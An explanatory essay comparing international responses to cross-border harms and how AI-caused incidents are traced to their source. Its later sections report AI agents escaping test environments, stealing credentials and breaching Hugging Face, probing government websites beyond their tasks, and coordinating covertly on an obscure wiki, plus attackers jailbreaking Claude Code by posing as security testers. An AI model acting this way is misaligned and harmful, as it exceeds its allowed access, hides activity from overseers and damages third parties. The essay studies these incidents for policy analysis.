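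In September 2020 President Putin proposed a "reset" in cyber relations with the United States, including an agreement on preventing incidents like the one their navies made in 1972. The following month, when Assistant Attorney General John Demers announced the charges against the GRU officers, he called the allegations "a useful lens" for judging that offer, according to SC Magazine. Gorbachev's proposals after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 had more success, but by the time governments adopted the treaties, Soviet engineers had spent a week in Vienna explaining what went wrong. Putin made his offer while still denying that his military was behind the attacks.

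Accusers have since been able to cite the norms. The Kyiv Independent reported that NATO's governing council called on Russia in July 2026 to stop activities that "disregard agreed international norms".

### Did Russian conduct change?

There is little sign that the sanctions deterred Russia. According to the 2020 charges, the GRU's Unit 74455 targeted investigators of the British poisoning in April 2018, within weeks of the American sanctions, and later attacked organisations in Georgia in 2018 and 2019. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a different GRU unit used destructive malware called WhisperGate against Ukrainian government bodies and critical organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for “Destabilizing Actions”*. An attack on the satellite company Viasat on the morning of the invasion did damage beyond Ukraine, as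 NotPetya had, cutting off internet customers elsewhere in Europe and the remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines.

In December 2025, attackers used new data-wiping malware against more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant and a factory. They failed to interrupt electricity or heat, according to Help Net Security's *EU and UK blacklist Russia’s cyber operators over efforts to destabilize Europe* (2026). The European Union blamed a unit of Russia's FSB.

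However, no malware blamed on Russia is known to have spread as widely as NotPetya since 2017. American officials had said they were punishing its uncontrolled spread, so the sanctions may have worked in that respect. But Russian planners had their own reasons to avoid another NotPetya, which had infected Russian companies and drawn attention to the unit behind it. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered without knowing what the planners discussed. Russia's continued hacking does not prove that sanctions cannot work either, because the measures of March 2018 were too weak to be much of a test.

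The accusers have changed their conduct more visibly. The Union took three years to sanction anyone over NotPetya, but about six and a half months to respond to the attack in Poland. On 13 July 2026 it announced its largest cyber sanctions package, covering nine people and four entities, and for the first time acted in parallel with Britain, according to *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), a statement from the EEAS, the Union's diplomatic service. This time the Union also publicly held a Russian state agency responsible. Its sanctions regime is not limited to Russia. Before the July package, it already covered 19 people and seven entities, including companies from China and Iran, according to Help Net Security's *EU sanctions Chinese company behind 65,000-device hack* (2026).

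## Is it rivalry, intent or shared danger that decides the response?

Chernobyl and NotPetya differ in intent, in how the accused government behaved and in whether an international agency was ready to draft rules, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Three other cases combine these features differently: the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983, a Swiss chemical spill in 1986, and COVID-19.

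### A rival, a deliberate shot and a new rule

On 1 September 1983 Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Alaska to Seoul, strayed about 500 kilometres off course into Soviet airspace. Soviet radar tracked it for about two and a half hours before a fighter pilot shot it down near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. Japanese ground stations recorded the pilot's radio messages, including "The target is destroyed." President Reagan played part of the recording in a televised address, reprinted in the Reagan Library's *KAL Massacre II*, and called the shooting a crime against humanity. The Soviet government first admitted firing the day after the address, but claimed that the airliner had been spying.

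The United States punished the Soviet Union mainly through aviation. On 8 September the White House (1983) announced that it was asking regulators to stop American sales of tickets on Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, and gave Aeroflot a week to close its American offices. How long these measures lasted would depend partly on whether Moscow explained itself, apologised and paid compensation. But Aeroflot had already lost the right to fly to the United States in January 1982, so it had little American business left to lose. Time's *Turning on the Heat* described Washington's first steps as mainly symbolic. Reagan kept a new grain deal with Moscow and continued the arms-control talks.

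Within about two weeks of the shooting, France proposed to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, a ban on using force against civil aircraft, according to Augustin's *ICAO and the Use of Force Against Civil Aerial Intruders* (1998). In March 1984 ICAO's council condemned the use of armed force against the airliner without naming the Soviet Union. The agency had no power to impose sanctions, and a Soviet delegate called the result "completely unjustified", according to The Press' *Moscow given 'harshest' rebuke* (1984). Two months later ICAO's members unanimously added the ban to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, and the Soviet delegation joined in the applause. The delegates had debated the ban for three weeks and said little about the Korean airliner, The Press' *Ban on shooting at civil planes approved* (1984)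 reported.

ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984) contains the new article, 3 *bis*, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and from endangering the people on board during an interception. In return, a state may order an aircraft to land if it enters its airspace without permission. Every country must make its own airlines obey such orders, with severe penalties for disobedience, and must prohibit the deliberate use of its civil aircraft for purposes inconsistent with the convention. The ban on using weapons does not alter states' rights under the UN Charter, which include self-defence.

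The Soviet Union could accept this text because it also gained something from it. Augustin reports that the Soviet draft would have had states refrain from using weapons against intruding airliners while preserving their right to protect their sovereignty and security. South Korea had wanted ICAO to be able to suspend or expel offenders, but the final text dropped this. The article did not require Moscow to admit wrongdoing. Like the notification convention after Chernobyl, it set rules for how every state should act in future incidents.

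Ratification was much slower than after Chernobyl. The Soviet government ratified the article in August 1990, but it took effect only in October 1998. ICAO now lists 164 parties, and the United States, which had led the accusations, is not among them.

It remains unclear whether the Soviet pilot knew he was firing at an airliner. Reagan said nobody could mistake the silhouette of a 747. But in a letter that the CIA (1986) later released, the agency's director, William Casey, told a senator that the Soviets had "initially misidentified" the plane and that nobody would ever know what the pilot and his controller were thinking at the end. Casey thought the question was irrelevant, because Soviet policy valued the sanctity of airspace above the safety of air travel. The pilot certainly fired deliberately, but the killing of civilians may have been reckless rather than intentional.

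Other shootings of airliners suggest that the response depends a good deal on who is accused. In 1973 Israeli fighters shot down a Libyan airliner that had strayed over Sinai, and in 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf. Augustin points out that both governments expressed sorrow, called the shooting an error, promised compensation as a goodwill payment and helped ICAO's investigators. Yet ICAO's assembly condemned Israel by name before the investigation had started, whereas its council described the American case as an accident that followed errors in identifying the aircraft. The Soviet Union tried and failed to add a clause condemning the destruction of the Iranian plane, similar to the one the council had adopted over the Korean plane. Augustin accepts that the facts of each case differed, but he thinks wider politics influenced ICAO perhaps even more than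 technical factors did.

### An accident in a friendly country

On 1 November 1986, six months after Chernobyl, a warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz caught fire near Basel, Switzerland. The firefighters' water washed about 30 tons of agricultural chemicals into the Rhine. Almost all the eels died along about 400 kilometres of the river, and waterworks as far away as the Netherlands stopped taking drinking water from it, according to *Schweizerhalle*, an account by the Swiss environment office (FOEN).

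Switzerland, like the Soviet Union, was slow to warn its neighbours. It admitted this at a ministers' meeting it had called, and its interior minister said he hoped any damage claims could be settled without legal action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Admit Delay in Rhine Toxic Spill Alert*. The next day Sandoz admitted it had underestimated the risk of storing the chemicals. The neighbours urged Switzerland to pass a law like the European Community's Seveso Directive, which regulates dangerous industrial sites, and Switzerland did so, according to ARIA, a French government database of accidents.

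The countries along the river had also shared a forum since 1950, the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR). In October 1987 their ministers adopted its Rhine Action Programme, which aimed to halve discharges of 40 dangerous chemicals within ten years, according to ICPR's *The turning point*. These limits applied to everyone on the river, including West Germany, which had large chemical plants there. Swissinfo reports that prosecutors charged only two people, both firefighters.

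Comparing Sandoz with Chernobyl comes closest to isolating the effect of rivalry, because both were accidents that the responsible government reported late. Both led to common rules within a year, though only one of the countries at fault was a rival. The Rhine rules went further, setting targets for cutting pollution, while the Chernobyl treaties only required governments to share information and consider requests for help. Rivalry may therefore limit how much states will accept from one another, but the difference could also arise because a few neighbours can agree more easily than the whole membership of the IAEA. The two cases also aren't independent, since the commission said in a press release, ICPR (2016), that Chernobyl had added to the alarm over the Rhine.

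### A disputed origin

Nobody has established how the COVID-19 pandemic began. In June 2025 an expert group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that much of the information needed to judge the possible explanations was missing, so all of them, including infection from an animal and a laboratory leak, remained open (WHO, 2025). China had not supplied hundreds of early virus sequences, details of animals sold at markets in Wuhan or information about safety in the city's laboratories. Other governments had not let WHO see their intelligence reports on the virus's origin, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. In an article that UNMC's *COVID's origins* reproduces, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though without certainty.

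Even the laboratory theory of the pandemic's origin usually describes an accident, but that didn't prevent a bitter quarrel. In 2020 President Trump blamed China for the pandemic and said that the virus might have come from a Wuhan laboratory. Australia called for an independent inquiry, and within weeks China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially because of dumping. If the tariffs were a response to that call, as many Australians believed, the accused state retaliated. The United States turned against the World Health Organization (WHO). When Trump ordered a second withdrawal from it in January 2025, he cited its handling of the pandemic and its failure to show independence from member states' political influence. The American government says the withdrawal took effect a year later, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article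 from the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News.

WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, with China's support, but postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the products made from them. By November 2026 they had held nine rounds of talks on it without a deal, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). No country can ratify the agreement until the annex is ready. The new deadline for the annex is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

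The pandemic treaty talks have stalled over sharing virus data and the products developed from virus samples, not over where COVID-19 came from. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), richer countries want scientists to have quick, easy access to data on new viruses. Chinese scientists provided such access in January 2020 by publishing the COVID-19 virus's genome, which helped others develop vaccines quickly. Poorer countries remember that the vaccines went to rich countries first, and want guarantees of a share of whatever companies develop from their samples.

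### The five cases compared

| | Chernobyl (1986) | NotPetya (2017) | Korean Air Lines 007 (1983) | Sandoz (1986) | COVID-19 (from 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accused state | Soviet Union, a rival | Russia, a rival | Soviet Union, a rival | Switzerland, neutral and friendly | China, a rival of the main accuser |
| Intent | Accident | Deliberate towards Ukraine, at least reckless elsewhere | Deliberate shot, perhaps at a misidentified target | Accident | Unknown; main theories are animal infection and a laboratory accident |
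| Shared exposure | Europe, and all countries with reactors | Connected companies worldwide | All countries with airliners | Countries along the Rhine | Every country |
| Existing forum | IAEA | UN expert talks, which had just failed | ICAO | ICPR | WHO |
| Conduct of the accused | Silence, then a frank account | Denial | Denial, then admission and a spying charge | Late warning, then admission | Early genome, later missing data |
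| Punishment | Public criticism only | Sanctions and criminal charges | Aviation sanctions | None for Switzerland | No joint sanctions |
| Rules | Two treaties in five months | Voluntary norms, no treaty on state attacks | Treaty amendment in eight months | Joint targets in eleven months | Agreement after five years, still incomplete |

Intent fits the punishments better than rivalry does. The Soviet Union was accused in two of the cases but faced sanctions in only one. Governments imposed sanctions in the two cases where the harm was intended, and not in the two clear accidents. However, the attackers were also the ones who denied what they had done, so the table doesn't show whether governments were responding to the intent or to the denial. The response to COVID-19 weakly suggests that intent matters more, since China's accusers complained bitterly about its secrecy and still did not agree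 on sanctions, but China's importance as a trading partner could explain that just as well.

Every case involved a shared danger and some effort to make rules. How far that effort gets seems to depend less on the danger than on what the proposed rule would make governments or companies give up. Governments lost almost nothing by agreeing not to shoot at airliners, because hardly any of them wanted to do it. A real ban on hacking would have deprived the larger powers of a tool they use themselves, and the pandemic annex would oblige drug companies to share what they make. A standing agency also helps, but WHO's members needed five years to reach an incomplete agreement, even though the agency had existed for seventy.

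With only five cases and seven features each, many other explanations would fit equally well. The cases are also famous, and incidents often become famous because governments reacted strongly. Less famous shootings of airliners drew weaker responses. Bulgarian fighters shot down an Israeli airliner in 1955, but three years later ICAO's council declined to send the question of new rules to its legal committee. After the Libyan airliner was shot down in 1973, France, Switzerland and Britain proposed an amendment much like the later one, but it failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed. Airliners were in much the same danger in those years as in 1983. Augustin can only suggest that states did not yet think the problem was big enough.

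### Learning about the technology or about the attacker

Punishment and rule-making can happen together because governments learn different things from accidents and attacks. Every owner of a technology learns something about it from an accident, whereas they learn about the attacker from an attack. After the Sandoz fire, a Dutch or German minister had reason to ask what was stored in warehouses at home and where the water would go if they burned. The fire destroyed Swiss public confidence in the chemical industry's self-inspections, according to *Rhine running red, fish dead* (2016), an article by the Swiss water research institute Eawag. A government that learns of such a problem in its own industry has reason to want common rules, even if they bind it too.

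An attack gives other owners less reason to examine themselves. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the destruction of the Korean airliner reflected "decisions and priorities characteristic of a system" rather than pilot error. In *One Year Later*, an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Hamm (1984) argued that the shooting had exposed the true nature of the Soviet regime, and concluded that the United States should rely on a strong defence rather than on arms-control agreements it could not verify. Nuclear missiles had nothing to do with the airliner, but if the shooting revealed what Soviet leaders were like, it was relevant to everything else they might do.

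Governments can draw both lessons from most incidents. Reagan also complained that Soviet military planes did not carry the international radio frequency that lost pilots use, a fault that equipment and procedures can fix. Western governments learned about Soviet secrecy as well as reactors from Chernobyl. A government's response depends partly on which lesson it considers more important, and at first it may not know whether the incident was an accident or an attack.

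### How the same evidence can condemn a rival and spare an ally

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how rivalry affects that judgment. It multiplies the initial odds that the harm was deliberate by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the harm was deliberate, divided by its probability if the harm was an accident.

Suppose a foreign AI agent shuts down a hospital's booking system and deletes the records of what it did. If 60% of agents used in deliberate attacks delete their records, and 20% of agents that cause harm by accident do too, deletion is three times as likely after a deliberate attack as after an accident.

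If the agent came from an ally, the government might initially see a 10% chance that the incident was intentional. Out of 100 such incidents, 10 would be attacks, 6 of them with deleted records, and 90 would be accidents, 18 of them with deleted records. Finding deleted records would therefore raise the chance of an attack to 6 in 24, or 25%.

For a rival, the government might start by putting the chance of an attack at 60%. Of 100 incidents, 60 would then be attacks, 36 of them with deleted records, and 40 would be accidents, 8 of them with deleted records. Attacks would therefore make up 36 of the 44 incidents with deleted records, or about 82%. A government that retaliates whenever it thinks an attack more likely than not would retaliate against the rival but not the ally. To raise its suspicion of the ally to 82%, it would need evidence about 40 times more likely after an attack than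 after an accident.

If rivals really do attack more often, the government is right to suspect them more. But the starting figure is usually a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a starting suspicion of 30% instead of 60%, the same evidence leads to only 56%. Officials can also count their suspicion twice. If they treat the deleted records as six times as likely under an attack because a rival's agent deleted them, the 60% becomes 90% instead of 82%.

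A denial is weak evidence when guilty and innocent governments would both issue one. Kirkpatrick asked why the Soviet government had not said that pilot error was to blame, if it was. The false denials did show that Moscow had something to hide, but a government that had shot down an airliner by mistake would also have had reason to hide it. Openness can be stronger evidence, provided that an attacker would find it hard to fake. If innocent operators are nine times as likely as attackers to hand over complete records, doing so lowers the probability that a rival attacked from 82% to 33%.

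## How is an AI harm traced to a source?

Complete records can clear an innocent operator, but only if someone kept them and will hand them over. After an AI incident, the victim has logs of activity on its own machines. The company that ran the model may have logs of every instruction the model received and everything it did in response. Investigators usually start with the victim's logs and try to work back to a person, and along the way they may identify a customer, a machine, an operator or a model.

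### What each kind of evidence identifies

A company that offers a model over the internet can use account and payment records to see which account sent an instruction, when, and who paid. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts "likely originating from China" that OpenAI banned. An account's country, like the territory an attack comes from, does not by itself show that a government was responsible. The account may also be registered under a false name, or used by someone who has its owner's leaked password.

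Server logs identify machines, usually by recording the internet addresses of the computers that made contact. Each address belongs to a network, often that of a company that rents out computers. In the autumn of 2026, an ad hoc group of researchers called the Swarmchasers studied a fleet of AI agents that was collecting data from Amap, the map service of the Chinese company Alibaba, and trying to get round its bot protections. The agents sent their results to online inboxes. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that 15 of the 16 inboxes the researchers could read had been created from the cloud service of Tencent, an Alibaba rival.

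A link to Tencent's cloud shows little by itself, since Tencent rents its cloud to others. The researchers also found that some of the traffic had passed through a relay labelled "hysandbox-ats", which suggested a connection to Tencent's Hunyuan models, although whoever runs a relay chooses its label. Their best clue was that a request reached one inbox a second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before its address appeared anywhere public, so whoever created the inbox was also running the agent.

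The operator's machines are the best evidence of who the operator is, because they can contain its tools, files and correspondence. Police sometimes seize them, and careless operators sometimes leave them open to the internet. In a conventional hacking case in August 2026, American authorities seized two web domains that they tied to a private firm in Nanjing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chinese hackers targeted NASA, Senate, Federal Reserve, and others, Justice Department says*. Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026) reports that the FBI said the hackers had sold stolen information to China's intelligence services, and that Beijing denied engaging in hacking. Even if the sales took place, they would not prove that the intelligence services ordered the theft. A seized machine may also belong to another of the attacker's victims.

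An agent's coding style or the name it gives itself can suggest which model it uses, but these clues are easy to misread. When the Swarmchasers contacted the Amap agents, some replied that they were Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The researchers analysed the agents' writing and thought this unlikely, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*. They thought it more plausible that Tencent had given the agents instructions like those in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. A less likely explanation was that the model had learned from text written by Claude. Tom's Hardware thought the agents were probably using Tencent's own models, but sources close to Tencent told the researchers that they were not. The researchers therefore had a probable operator but could not be certain of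 the model, and Tencent had not officially responded.

### Four days with an unknown attacker

Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems on 16 July 2026, three days after the intrusion ended. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. Its staff had reconstructed the events from a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions and had informed the police. They did not know which model the attacker had used, or whether it was "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". Whether the model was hosted mattered to the search for the attacker, because a company hosting it might have records of the attack.

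Hugging Face did not name or hint at a state suspect. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* likewise referred to unidentified "attackers". No government is publicly known to have accused a foreign state before OpenAI came forward, though the police may have had private suspicions.

A government that already distrusted a rival could still have found reasons to blame it. The agents had stolen credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face had to separate real damage from what it called decoy activity. One would expect the same of a hostile intelligence service. But the software seemed to be built on a tool for security research, which pointed away from such a service. The only Chinese model Hugging Face mentioned was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model its own staff had used to analyse the attack after commercial models refused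 to process the attacker's commands.

OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, but nothing yet linked that activity to Hugging Face.

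On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the theft. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported its public admission the next day.

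None of these matches would have been conclusive alone. The agents had found many of the credentials on the open internet, where others could have found them. An intruder at OpenAI could have launched the attack from its server. The outside account belonged to a customer of the third company, and that customer's credential had leaked, so police who relied on the account records might have questioned someone uninvolved. OpenAI could be sure only because it could look up what its own agents had done.

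OpenAI could also identify the models involved from its logs. It attributed most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was just as exact about an incident in its own tests. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

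But OpenAI had collected evidence of trouble for weeks without understanding it. Its staff investigated an alert on 27 June, traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline, but the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

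### Resemblance without proof

Outsiders without the operator's logs must rely largely on resemblance. Transluce, an American nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, did so in two reports in September 2026. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used the public records of a service that opens web pages on a user's behalf to identify three attempts to hack providers of public data. They linked two to a swarm of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched, but did not directly link the third, against the University of New Mexico.

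A week later, on 30 September, the team reported two more failed attempts. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all the tagged requests matched a question about school counsellors and bullying in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) published by Google. The agents were probably trying to answer that question rather than attack the department.

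The other target was Library and Archives Canada, which received 899 requests on 28 May and 9 June from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attack code. Cable and colleagues noted that the agents used the same web archive as those in the Education Department case, sought similarly obscure data and also probed for weaknesses. But the team wrote of the Canadian attempts, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI".

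That caution was justified, because other companies' agents may behave the same way. In October Transluce's *Incident Investigations* listed a volunteer's finding that the Chinese models MiniMax and GLM and the American model Grok had also tried to get round website restrictions while answering benchmark questions. In two other cases on the list, both the model and the operator are unknown. If, say, 80% of OpenAI's swarms and 60% of other companies' swarms would leave the pattern seen in Canada, then by Bayes' rule finding that pattern multiplies the odds that OpenAI was responsible by only about 1.3.

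The "oai" tags are stronger evidence, though they are easy to forge. Forgery is less likely because a forger in June would have had to frame OpenAI before its agents became notorious in July. According to Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website*, OpenAI has acknowledged activity on American government sites and described most of it as routine tasks that went too far.

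News reports blurred some of these distinctions. A summary of Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) said the evidence pointed to "rogue Google and OpenAI agents". But in the Education Department case, Google had only written the test question, which anyone can put to any model.

Reports also differ on what OpenAI said about Canada. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had tried to reach public information on Canadian government sites. According to *ИИ-агенты пытались взломать правительственные сайты США и Канады*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the company said only that it was aware of reports that AI models had done so. Canada's cyber centre found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems.

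### What "high confidence" means

Intelligence analysts distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in that judgment. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for American agencies, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. Confidence depends on how good the sources and reasoning are. An analyst might judge that a rival was very likely behind an attack, but with low confidence because the claim depended on one doubtful informant.

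Companies and independent researchers use similar words but don't necessarily follow these definitions. In TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, the independent researcher Rowan Howard-Jones calls it "highly likely" that OpenAI operated agents that repeatedly queried a United Nations statistics site, based partly on labels in the traffic such as "CHATGPTTEST1". Readers can judge such a claim if they can see the evidence. Cable and colleagues published their data, so anyone who doubts their attributions can examine the requests.

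### An American model and a Chinese operator

Anthropic published much less evidence for a more serious accusation. In November 2025 it announced that attackers had used Claude Code, its coding tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Its summary, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), assessed "with high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The longer report released with it calls them a Chinese state-sponsored group without that qualification.

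Neither document explains how Anthropic reached this conclusion. The longer report describes a well-resourced, professionally coordinated operation that apparently handed over its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. Those details would fit several states equally well. Distinctive malware often helps investigators connect a new attack with an old one, but these attackers relied overwhelmingly on publicly available tools. Anthropic could see their accounts and everything they typed, but some of what they typed was false, because they posed as employees of legitimate security firms running defensive tests.

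Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file signatures, which other organisations can use to look for the same intruder and test the attribution. Anthropic also corrected its summary the day after publication. The summary had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, when it had made thousands in total, often several per second. The error is a reason to want the evidence for the report's other claims, though it has no bearing on who the attackers were.

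Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding its evidence. It worked with the authorities during the investigation, and may have relied on intelligence that it was not free to publish. Revealing how it recognised the group could help the group avoid detection next time. But Anthropic also had an interest in naming a state, because being outwitted by a state looks better than being outwitted by amateurs. Without the evidence, outsiders can treat the attribution only as the judgment of a company that was well placed to make it.

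### What companies know and governments don't

A model's developer is well placed to trace an attack because it can see how the model was used in the operation. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion. A government watching the victims' networks would have seen the intrusions but could not easily have told which commands came from a person and which from a model. To find out, it would have needed the developer's records or the attackers' machines.

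Developers are better placed than governments to connect an act to a model and an account, but they can see only how their own service is used. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that it could see only how the attackers used Claude. Governments are better placed to connect an operator to a state because, unlike developers, they can tap an official's telephone, recruit an informant in a foreign ministry or seize a server, all of which may help to show who gave the orders.

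A developer may also withhold what it knows. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, independent researchers describe about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's shared answers to a task. Fortune (2026) reports that this lasted roughly two months. The researchers could read only the posts, while OpenAI had the agents' internal reasoning. They believe OpenAI's employees discovered the posts and probably intervened, because activity fell sharply a day later. But the Reuters journalists Satter and Seetharaman reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had kept the wider activity quiet for months, and that its agents had used more than ten other undisclosed sites in the same way.

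Outsiders can check a developer's account if the developer lets them in. After the Hugging Face breach, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. OpenAI had already admitted responsibility. A company that denied involvement would have less reason to invite investigators, and a foreign government could not easily force it to.

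## Why do governments sometimes not name the state they suspect?

Governments often name the states they suspect. The think tank interface, then called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, compared four countries' official attributions of cyber operations, 164 in total, of which 109 were American. Nobody can count the cases in which a government kept its suspicion secret, because they leave no public record. Outsiders know only about the ones that leaked, usually through unnamed officials, and those cases may not be typical.

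### What silence protects

Egloff and Smeets, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, set out what a government should weigh before it accuses anyone. Intruders learn from an accusation that somebody was watching them, and the evidence may show them how. If they then change their methods or abandon the operation, the accuser loses a source of intelligence, and so perhaps does an allied agency following the same hackers.

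The size of this loss depends on how the government got its evidence. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian GRU officers in a car full of hacking equipment near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. When the Dutch government announced this in October, it showed the men's passports and a receipt for their taxi from the GRU barracks to the airport. The government lost little or no intelligence by publishing this evidence. Publishing the same facts would have been much harder if Dutch spies had found them inside the GRU's computers.

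A public accusation can also make a quarrel harder to contain. Egloff and Smeets warn that it can entrench distrust and limit the accuser's options, and that a state which has already received private complaints may see a public one as an escalation. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals sometimes keep each other's secrets to prevent a limited war from growing. Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft during the Korean War, and Washington knew but kept quiet because publicity would have increased the pressure to widen the war. Cyber-attacks are harder to keep secret, since security companies, journalists or other victims may expose them even if the government stays silent.

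Timing matters too, because an accusation can spoil negotiations on another subject, though it can also help them. In 2014 the United States unsealed charges against Chinese military hackers while officials were preparing a summit, and Egloff and Smeets credit the charges with making cybersecurity a presidential priority.

A government that names a culprit will also have to explain what it will do next, and if it has no response to offer, it may only show its weakness. It may also be accusing a rival of something it does itself, since most states spy and international law has few rules on peacetime espionage.

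Finally, some attackers want people to know who they are. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) examines when attackers claim credit. A later study by the same researchers found that this depends on the attack's goals and on whether the attacker is a state, according to UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*. An attacker who wants to force a concession needs at least the victim to know who is demanding it. Egloff and Smeets imagine ISIS knocking some British government websites offline for a while. Blaming ISIS would not shame it, and might make people fear that it could do far worse.

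### What naming can achieve

Governments name states to set standards of behaviour, to deter further attacks, to disrupt the attackers' work, to warn potential victims and to rally allies. Their intelligence agencies may also want the credit, which can help them defend their budgets. Egloff adds in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* that public attribution serves different functions in the short, medium and long term.

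There is better evidence that public disclosures disrupt hacking groups than that they deter them. Egloff and Smeets cite researchers at Columbia University who studied nine groups and found that disclosures "unequivocally failed" to deter similar behaviour but did lead the groups to pause their operations. Warnings may work better when they name a state. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the American National Security Agency (NSA), said that network administrators fix a flaw sooner if they hear that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting it.

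The Dutch case shows that waiting can help a government win support. The Netherlands, Britain and the United States used the six months after the arrests to seek backing from others, and within a day of the announcement seventeen other states and two international organisations had supported them. But never naming the suspected state carries a risk, because, as Egloff and Smeets note, others can read long tolerance of an activity as acceptance that it is legitimate.

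### The stolen American personnel records

In July 2015 the United States revealed that intruders had taken records on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles the government's staff records. According to SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, unnamed officials said President Obama's administration would not publicly blame China, partly because it did not want to reveal its evidence. Roll Call's *U.S. Likely Won’t Publicly Blame China for OPM Hack* (2015) noted that officials also tended to regard the theft of government data as traditional espionage. Anonymous sources who spoke to The Daily Beast also mentioned timing, as China was a party to the nuclear negotiations with Iran, then in their final days, and its president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington in September.

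The government's suspicion of China became public despite its official silence. CrowdStrike, a security firm with close ties to American law enforcement, used forensic information from the government to trace the breach to hackers "affiliated with the Chinese government". According to WFDD, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China in public remarks, half-jokingly saluted the hackers and said American spies would have done the same. At the end of July The Washington Times (2015) reported that the administration had decided to retaliate and, as a deterrent, to be "a bit more public" about its responses. Officials had also told Reuters (2015) that the government could impose penalties and tell only China what they were for. Such penalties might deter China, but other governments would learn nothing from them.

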